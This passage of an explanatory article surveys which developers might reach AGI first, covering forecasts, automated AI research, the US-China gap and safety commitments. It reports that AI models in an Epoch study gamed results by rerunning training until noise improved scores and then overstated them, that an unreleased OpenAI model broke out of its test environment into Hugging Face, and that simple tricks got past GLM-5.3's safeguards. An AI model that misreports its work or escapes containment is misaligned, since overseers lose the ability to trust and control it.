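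MIRI said in 2017 that no project met all these conditions, and Yudkowsky still knew of none in September 2021. He said nobody seemed able to run a large, secret machine-learning project staffed entirely by trustworthy people. If 150 employees knew a company's most important ideas, he expected some to talk about them over a beer. A company that became secretive only once AGI was obviously close would be too late, because its rivals would already have nearly everything they needed and could catch up in about three months.

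One participant in the 2021 discussion thought this standard was stricter than necessary. They suggested that a developer could use AI only for well-defined problems and have people check that they understood each answer. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be safe, but said that an AI so limited would be too weak to stop the next developer from building a dangerous one. His standard therefore depends on his belief that the first careful project must stop all the others. Someone who expects governments to do that could accept a less powerful system and a less secretive developer. Yudkowsky predicted that governments would not prepare for AI or coordinate competently, according to MIRI's summary of the 2021 conversations.

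Scaling laws made the standard harder to meet, because its conditions began to conflict. A project with enough computing power needed billions of dollars from investors, who would want products and profits, and hundreds of staff, who would make secrets hard to keep. Yudkowsky wanted to work with about five people he trusted, in a group sealed off from the rest of a laboratory. He said he would be interested if DeepMind set up something like this. Anthropic seemed to him "a package deal", and he wasn't sure it had time to work with him or wanted to do much besides make its models bigger.

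## 2023 to 2026: how forecasters judge which developer will be first

By 2023 few organisations could pay for the largest training runs. Forecasters mostly compared five American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk founded that year. Chinese developers were some months behind the leaders. Forecasters disagreed about the order of the five because some compared the companies' models, while others compared their chips, money or staff. By 2026 many thought the best sign was how much a company's own AI was speeding up its research, since a company that gained enough from this might get far ahead of the rest.

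### FutureSearch's ranking

In January 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch ranked the five companies on five measures to predict which would have the best AI systems at the end of the year. This question is narrower than who will reach AGI first, but the reasoning is similar. The rankings and simple averages below come from FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*. The last column counts talent and automated research twice.

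| Company | Models | Data | Compute | Talent | Automated research | Average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.3 |

Google comes first if all the criteria count equally. FutureSearch ranked Anthropic first because it thought talent and automated research mattered more than the other criteria, and it put Google and OpenAI second, perhaps tied. It didn't publish exact weights, but doubling the weight of those two criteria puts Anthropic ahead, with a weighted average rank of 2.1 (15/7) to Google's 2.3 (16/7). The two companies tie when talent and automated research count 1.75 times as much as the other criteria.

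The data column also has a large effect on the result. FutureSearch noted that Anthropic had perhaps the best models despite having the least data, and took this as strong evidence that data matters less than people think. Without that column, Anthropic averages 2.0 and Google 2.25, even with equal weights.

Ranks also don't show how far apart the companies are. FutureSearch considered the top three "effectively tied" on model quality, but they still score 1, 2 and 3, just as they would if the gaps between them were huge.

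### What the yardsticks measure

Forecasters usually judge model quality by test scores. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, so two models with almost the same index score can differ widely in usefulness.

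Test scores also favour the skills that are easiest to train. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of its measures, which mostly covered programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects, so developers can improve their models by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Skills that are harder to check may not have improved as quickly.

Compute limits how large a model a company can train and how many experiments it can run. FutureSearch ranked Google first because Google designs its own chips and doesn't depend on anyone else's data centres. But a company that lacks compute can rent it, even from a competitor's owner. According to TMTPost, Anthropic, which FutureSearch had ranked last, agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, or nearly $45 billion over three years. SpaceX now owns xAI, which FutureSearch had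 ranked second.

Google also has the most data, from Search, YouTube, Gmail and other services, and Meta has nearly as much from Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The amount of data is a poor guide to its usefulness. xAI has access to everything people post on X, but FutureSearch thought this data was too narrow to help much. It thought OpenAI was starting to get highly relevant data from people's conversations with ChatGPT.

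Talent is harder to measure. FutureSearch put Anthropic first because it thought the company had the most brilliant and motivated staff and lost the fewest of them. It suspected that Google's researchers lacked drive and that xAI's had joined for the money. Outsiders can't easily check such opinions. Counting staff is more objective but no more reliable, since two projects to simulate the brain were among the four largest in the 2020 survey of AGI projects.

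Money pays for chips and researchers. A shortage of it can stop a company from competing, but having more than a rival doesn't guarantee a better model. Meta has spent enormous sums without catching the leaders. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, claims that cash "often translates linearly to model quality". This contradicts the scaling laws, under which each further improvement takes far more compute than the last.

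All these measures leave out the models that companies have not released, which matter most if the first AGI appears inside a company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's internal models show progress speeding up, while its public models alone could suggest a single jump in capability followed by progress at the old rate. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

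### Why automated research could widen a lead

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, is the best-known account of how automated research might decide the race. In it, an imaginary American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on building AI that is good at AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. A later system triples the pace, and by mid-2027 AI agents do most of the research and progress is ten times as fast. OpenBrain has a superintelligence by the end of 2027.

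A threefold speed-up here means the company makes as much progress in a week as it would have made in three weeks without AI. The measure includes the time experiments take to run, so AI that writes code three times as fast will speed up research less than threefold.

Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its AI triples the pace of its research. By the time a follower reaches the same point three months later, the leader has done work that would previously have taken nine months. The follower then speeds up too and stays three months behind, but the gap in capability has tripled.

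This calculation assumes that the follower can't use the leader's AI, although most leading developers sell access to theirs. Suppose instead that the leader releases its system after one month and the follower immediately triples its pace. During that month the leader does three months of work at the old pace and the follower does one, so the gap grows from three months of work to five and stays there. The follower can now do that work in about seven weeks, so it trails by less time than it did at the start. Automated research therefore widens a lead mainly when a developer keeps its best systems to itself.

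The scenario includes other ways for a lead to shrink, such as China stealing one of OpenBrain's models. Research may also become harder as it advances. If human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten years, AI working 100 times as fast would run out after 18 to 37 days, and other developers could then catch up.

FutureSearch accepted the main argument and said the company that built the best cycle of AI improving AI research would win the race. It had helped write the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, so its support isn't independent evidence.

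### How far automated research has come

Progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised this to about 75%.

Stronger evidence for the theory came from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

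Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) details the calculation. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

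METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Some researchers had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of this for themselves. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. If this is right, its lead depends partly on secrets that rivals could use.

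The study prompted the *AI 2027* team to change its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than the scenario had predicted. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

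A speed-up of 1.7 times would turn a three-month lead into about five months of work at the old pace, much less than the nine months in the earlier example. METR studied only Anthropic in this way. If OpenAI and Google have sped up by the same amount, each company's lead or lag in calendar time is unchanged.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a useful training method without help, a more demanding task (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch chose a method in which an AI learns from its own previous mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for the models to have seen it. Epoch then gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to develop a method that would beat a strong existing one.

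Neither model came close to the human researchers' method. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and accounting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced better scores, and their reports made the results look better than they were. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably been trained on the human researchers' paper, did best but still couldn't match their method. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them.

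The two studies are compatible, because a company can double its pace if AI does most of the engineering while people choose the ideas and check the results, even if AI can't do a whole project alone. The models Epoch tested, Fable 5 and Sol, were also no longer the newest when it published. Owen and Bye stressed that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

METR's tests of public models show a similar divide between kinds of work. One measure is the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests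 useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like programming, because it can take months to find out whether the choice was right.

Forecasters still have no agreed way to compare companies on automated research. Epoch AI divides the work of a leading AI company into more than 60 tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to measure how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed multiplier to get the added speed, then estimate how quickly that doubles. Engineers who work 1.5 times as fast with AI would work twice as fast after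 one doubling and three times as fast after two. Both approaches need internal company information, and the companies choose what to publish.

### What prediction questions suggest

People have been able to forecast which company will develop the first AGI on Metaculus since August 2025. The forecasts for the three favourites have changed as follows:

| Date | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic | Forecasters |
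|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 61 |
| November 2025 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% | 61 |
| June 2026 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 78 |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the forecasts between November 2025 and June 2026, but OpenAI's share hardly changed. Most of Anthropic's gain came from developers outside the top three, whose combined share fell from about 26% to 19%. Forecasters had apparently become more confident that one of the top three would be first, without becoming much less confident in Alphabet.

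These figures deserve little weight. Even later in 2026, only 98 people had made a forecast, compared with about 1,900 on Metaculus' main question about when the first general AI system will arrive. At least 17 people joined between November and June, so new participants may explain part of Anthropic's rise. The June figures also came before OpenAI released Astra and METR published its study of Anthropic.

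### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in December 2026

Anthropic has the strongest case for being ahead. Fable 5.2 clearly beat Astra on Epoch's real work, and FutureSearch's January prediction that Anthropic would lead at the end of the year looks right so far. Pejic reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, and raised $107 billion from its stock market listing and a private share sale. The money should help with its main weakness in January, a shortage of its own computing power.

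OpenAI is close behind, and ahead at some tasks. When it released Astra in September, it said the model outperformed Claude and Gemini (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*). The Financial Times described the launch as an attempt to win back the technical lead from Anthropic. Sam Altman admitted OpenAI had fallen behind its targets in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and its head of compute said it should have bought even more.

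Google's models did not top Epoch's index in November, but its resources are the hardest to match. It owns its chips, its data centres and products that reach billions of people. In January FutureSearch had heard that Google's engineers were using AI agents surprisingly little for programming. If that was still true in December, Google was missing some of the gains that METR measured at Anthropic.

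A serious accident can also change which developer is ahead without affecting any of the measures forecasters use. In the summer of 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI froze some research and tightened its controls. It also paused the training of another model after finding new safety problems. A rival that kept working could have caught up or moved further ahead during these pauses.

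### Altman's forecast of an internal AGI

Altman told TIME magazine in August 2026 that OpenAI had not quite reached AGI, but would have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of the year. *OpenAI押注Astra*, an article by 董 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, relays this interview and others with OpenAI's leaders. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, thought the company was 80% of the way to AGI. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said that, given a paper or an idea for an experiment, Astra could run the experiment and return the results, which used to take an OpenAI researcher a week. By that standard, OpenAI had met its 2026 goal of automating the work of a research intern.

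OpenAI had not announced an internal AGI by early December, so Altman's forecast had not yet come true, with a few weeks left before its deadline. Greg Brockman said in September that OpenAI might already have reached AGI, but his remark doesn't show that the forecast came true, because Altman was predicting a system that he himself would call AGI.

Outsiders couldn't learn much from an announcement either. TMTPost pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI can check what Chen's 80% is a percentage of. It said a better test would be whether OpenAI can show that an internal system clearly outperforms people on a broad, independently chosen set of economically valuable tasks. Without such a test, Altman could meet his own deadline just by calling a system AGI.

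### Why analysts name different front-runners

Analysts disagree partly because they assume different timescales. If AI takes over most AI research in 2027, the companies with the best models and the most automated research already have a large advantage, which favours Anthropic and perhaps OpenAI. If AGI takes until 2030, the estimate on Metaculus in early December, Google has several years to use its chips and profits. This may be why Metaculus forecasters prefer Alphabet.

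Forecasters also disagree about what is holding the companies back. Pejic thinks it is money, so he sees the race as between Anthropic and Google. He points out that OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, though their accounts are not fully comparable. He also expects OpenAI to struggle to sell shares at a good price. But OpenAI has been spending heavily on compute, so some of this loss may be the cost of catching up. Pejic's argument is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI can keep spending at this rate, but it is not a good reason to doubt that its models are competitive now.

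Which developer is judged to be first also depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's definition suits a company whose models are good at using office software. The Metaculus criteria include a robotics task, so a company could be the first to automate most office work or AI research and still not be the first to meet them.

### xAI, Meta and the new start-ups

In January 2026 xAI looked like the company most likely to upset the ranking. It had just raised $20 billion and planned to expand its Colossus data centre from 100,000 advanced chips to more than a million. FutureSearch thought xAI might overtake Google in its ability to train large models, but found the latest Grok models disappointing. By December Grok still had little influence in the market, according to Pejic, and its owner was earning money by renting computing power to Anthropic.

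Meta has had a similar problem. It had plenty of chips, data and money in January, but FutureSearch called its Llama 4 model "a bust" and wasn't sure whether Meta's very high pay for researchers was working. Both companies could still recover, since they can afford to keep trying.

Well-known researchers have also founded start-ups that aim to build AGI or automate research. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when each of six such start-ups will first have a frontier model. A model counts as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index or, when the company doesn't release its models, if reporters and independent experts credibly judge it to be that good. Each forecast's range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

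| Start-up | Founder | Raised so far | Median date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | about $8 billion | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin | about $4.6 billion | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | over $2 billion | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | $1.1 billion | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
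| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean | first round not complete | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | about $1 billion | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

Safe Superintelligence is the nearest modern equivalent of the small team that Yudkowsky once imagined. It has about 50 employees and does not plan to release products while it works. But it has $5 billion from the chip maker Nvidia and priority access to Nvidia's next generation of chips, which should increase its computing power about tenfold.

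Thinking Machines and Reflection AI have released models, so their progress is easier to judge. Thinking Machines' first model, Inkling, came thirteenth of about 100 on one index. The index had changed its scale by the time Reflection released Beam 1.0 in October. Beam scored 30, and fifth place at that point required 54.

FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build a superintelligence before any of the six has anything serious to offer. It thinks anyone who invests in them must doubt that AI will soon improve itself. It expects that by the end of 2028 none of them will have more than about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI plans for its Stargate data centres. This is a strong argument against them if today's methods lead to AGI. Anthropic reached the front less than five years after it was founded, but the largest training runs were much cheaper when it started.

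The argument is weaker for Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs, which are trying different methods. Silver wants AI to learn from its own experience instead of from human data, and LeCun believes that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. FutureSearch acknowledges that an index of language models would capture little of their progress. The late dates for these two companies are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if their founders were right.

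### A government project

Forecasters think a government project is unlikely to be first. On Metaculus in 2026, they gave an 11% chance that the group responsible for the first AGI would be part of a government project and an 87% chance that it would be part of a for-profit company. On an earlier question by MaxR, a Metaculus user, forecasters gave universities a 4% chance.

The forecasters do expect a government to try to build AGI. Their median date for the launch of a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo was February 2028, nearly three years before they then expected the first general AI system, in November 2030. A government starting in 2028 would be far behind the companies unless it used their models, staff and data centres. In *AI 2027*, the American government supports OpenBrain instead of building a competitor, while China brings its best researchers together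 in a single state-backed project.

A government could match the spending of a large technology company, but taking control of an existing developer would be quicker than building a new one. The first AGI might then come from a company working under government direction, which would make it hard to say whether the company or the government had got there first.

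## Chinese developers: how far behind they are, and who has reached them about safety

China's best-known AI developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, which makes the GLM models). They release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. In late 2026 these open models were roughly three to seven months behind the best public American models, depending on the skill. Safety organisations have worked mostly with Chinese scientists and one state-backed laboratory, and have had much less visible contact with the companies closest to the lead.

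### Measuring a lag in months

Researchers can express a lag in months by taking one model's test score and finding when a rival's model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so by 3 December it was 93 days, or about three months.

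Most other estimates of the lag are longer. They come from Epoch AI, whose cybersecurity figure appears in Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*; the American and British governments' AI testing centres, in CAISI (2026) and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*; and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

| Source | Date | What the tests cover | Models | Lag |
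|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | length of task completed | open-weight models | 4.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general ability | best open-weight models | 4 months |
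| CAISI | May 2026 | five subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, but they are still a fair guide to the national gap because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. The best American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind by Raschka's measure.

Raschka and Epoch AI get different answers mainly because they test different skills. In Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Epoch also published its figure before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available, and some of its scores rest on only a few tests. But Kimi is also further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched an Anthropic model from June at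 attacking three simulated computer networks. That put it about six months behind by December, twice Raschka's figure for its general ability.

Estimates of the lag also depend on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the American leaders. CAISI used nine tests, two of them unpublished, and put the lag at eight months. V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but on an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI is part of the American government, which is competing with China, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

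To combine the tests, CAISI treated the models like students sitting the same exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then found the values of θ and δ that best fitted the results. On its published scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 12 times V4's.

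The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. According to Mozilla, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the length doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found in November, the same lag means tasks 2.3 times as long. But Mozilla also found that open-weight models were improving faster than closed ones. If so, the lag should shrink.

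These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released publicly. Suppose American developers hold a new model for four months before releasing it, while Chinese developers hold theirs for one. A public lag of three months would then be a true lag of six. American companies have probably held models back for longer. OpenAI delayed Astra for extra safety tests, for example, and Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. But Chinese companies have started to do the same. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax kept some abilities out of the public version of its M4 model and planned to offer them only to certain Chinese research institutions. If this becomes common, tests of open-weight models will make China look further behind than it is.

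### Could a Chinese developer be first?

Many people first took this possibility seriously in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. OpenAI had introduced the first well-known model of this kind only 130 days earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an analysis from that month that found R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

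Moonshot caused a similar shock in July 2026 with Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at programming the visible parts of websites. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, R1 had shown how fast a Chinese company could change direction, and K3 showed that one could also scale up known methods with far fewer resources than its American rivals.

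The headline overstated K3's performance. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so in about 20 cases.

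People who think China could still reach AGI first point out that it trains more engineers than the United States and generates more than twice as much electricity, which data centres need in huge amounts. They also note that its government could put the country's best researchers and chips into a single project, as it does in the *AI 2027* scenario. These advantages matter more if AGI is a decade away than if it arrives in 2027.

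Chinese developers may also learn from their rivals' models through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. The Decoder said K3's poor hacking results were consistent with the accusation, perhaps because Claude's safeguards stop it from giving the answers K3 would need to copy. Distillation can keep a developer close to the leader, but it is much less help in getting ahead.

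The main argument against a Chinese developer reaching artificial general intelligence first is the limited supply of advanced chips, because the American government has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. It estimates that OpenAI used roughly 11 times as many for GPT-5 and xAI roughly 86 times as many for Grok 4, though it calls both figures speculative. Yet K2.5, released six months after Grok 4, scored slightly higher on Epoch's general index, so a follower can evidently match an earlier model with far less computing power.

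Chinese companies have also adapted to the chip shortage. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Asia Society, 2026) gives the impressions of visitors to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, who found that developers no longer treated the shortage as a crisis. The developers still wanted more high-end chips, and their engineers were spending time making models run on Chinese ones. On this evidence, a Chinese developer is more likely to stay a few months behind than to reach AGI first, unless it finds a method that needs much less computing power.

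A lead of a few months may not be enough for safety. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The limited release gave defenders about five months before Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that Z.ai's model had similar abilities and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

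Z.ai argued that defenders need open models too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports a good example. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face turned to American models for help investigating, but they refused, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai also admitted that it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

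### Talks between governments and between scientists

The American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In September they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything down (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). China's foreign ministry had dismissed American developers' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that leaders' support would produce "a channel rather than a process" unless both countries had agencies able to test models and define thresholds.

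Scientists from the two countries had been meeting since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The meetings took place in Oxford that year, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao attended the Shanghai meeting.

In Beijing the participants agreed on red lines for AI development, including a ban on building AI that can copy or improve itself without human involvement, seek power or deceive its creators. In Venice they proposed a way to enforce these limits, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines, and countries could deny market access to those that broke global standards. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public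 Good* (2024) also called for research into checking such claims independently.

The dialogues showed that prominent scientists in both countries could agree on specific dangers. But the statements aren't binding, and outsiders can't tell whether they changed any company's plans. The limit on self-improvement has had little visible effect in the United States, where leading developers are openly automating their own research.

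### Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, has worked more directly on how Chinese developers assess risk. In 2025 it wrote the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework bases risk assessment on where people will use a model, where a threat might come from and which of the model's abilities would make harm possible.

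The laboratory then tested models under this framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, strategic deception, and AI research that escapes human control. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report the following February under the same title. The framework and test reports are the clearest product of safety engagement in China, because anyone can read them. However, Shanghai AI Laboratory does not make the leading Chinese models, and its use of the framework doesn't show that DeepSeek or Moonshot follows anything similar.

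Concordia AI also runs a public platform that monitors the risks of leading models. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in August 2026 that the platform's risk scores had risen severalfold. In October a Concordia delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters on international cooperation, according to Maxwell's *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (2026). Neither activity shows how much access Concordia has inside the Chinese companies.

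Concordia AI's connection with the Shanghai AI Laboratory may matter more for its effect on official standards. Concordia's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a national group on AI safety standards and called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at its first meeting. The second version of China's national AI safety framework also gave more attention to catastrophic risks and open-weight models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Concordia's ideas may have contributed to this, but no public evidence separates its influence from that of the many officials and academics involved.

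### What Chinese companies have promised

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign safety commitments. Two other Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not sign. The signatories promised to publish a frontier safety framework, which is a set of rules tying dangerous capabilities to safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published one, none of them Chinese.

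China's AI industry association drew up its own voluntary commitments in December 2024, and 17 companies signed them, including DeepSeek. They promised to test their models for serious dangers and to be open about what the models could do. Early in 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes it as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

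Companies have published little to show that they keep these promises. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers since 2021. It found published safety results for only 31, and only nine of those had results by the time of launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

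Safety organisations can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Such tests can reveal weak safeguards in a published model, but not what the company knew before release or what it is building now.

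DeepSeek went further around the beginning of December 2026, when it published a policy on systemic risks with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Ma's report on the policy appeared in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, and outsiders have not had time to see whether DeepSeek follows it. The Asia Society's visitors had found that Chinese developers generally treated safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than as a research priority. If they were right, safety organisations may achieve more by influencing China's standards than by trying to persuade its companies one at a time.

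## 2023 to 2026: outside testing and written safety commitments

Anyone can test an open-weight model, but outsiders can examine the leading American models before release only if the developer agrees. Since 2023 safety organisations have pressed developers for this access and asked them to put in writing what they will do if a test shows that a model is dangerous. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has been central to both efforts.

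### The first tests of GPT-4 and Claude

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. ARC Evals worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggested on its first website that it might one day certify companies that met voluntary safety standards.

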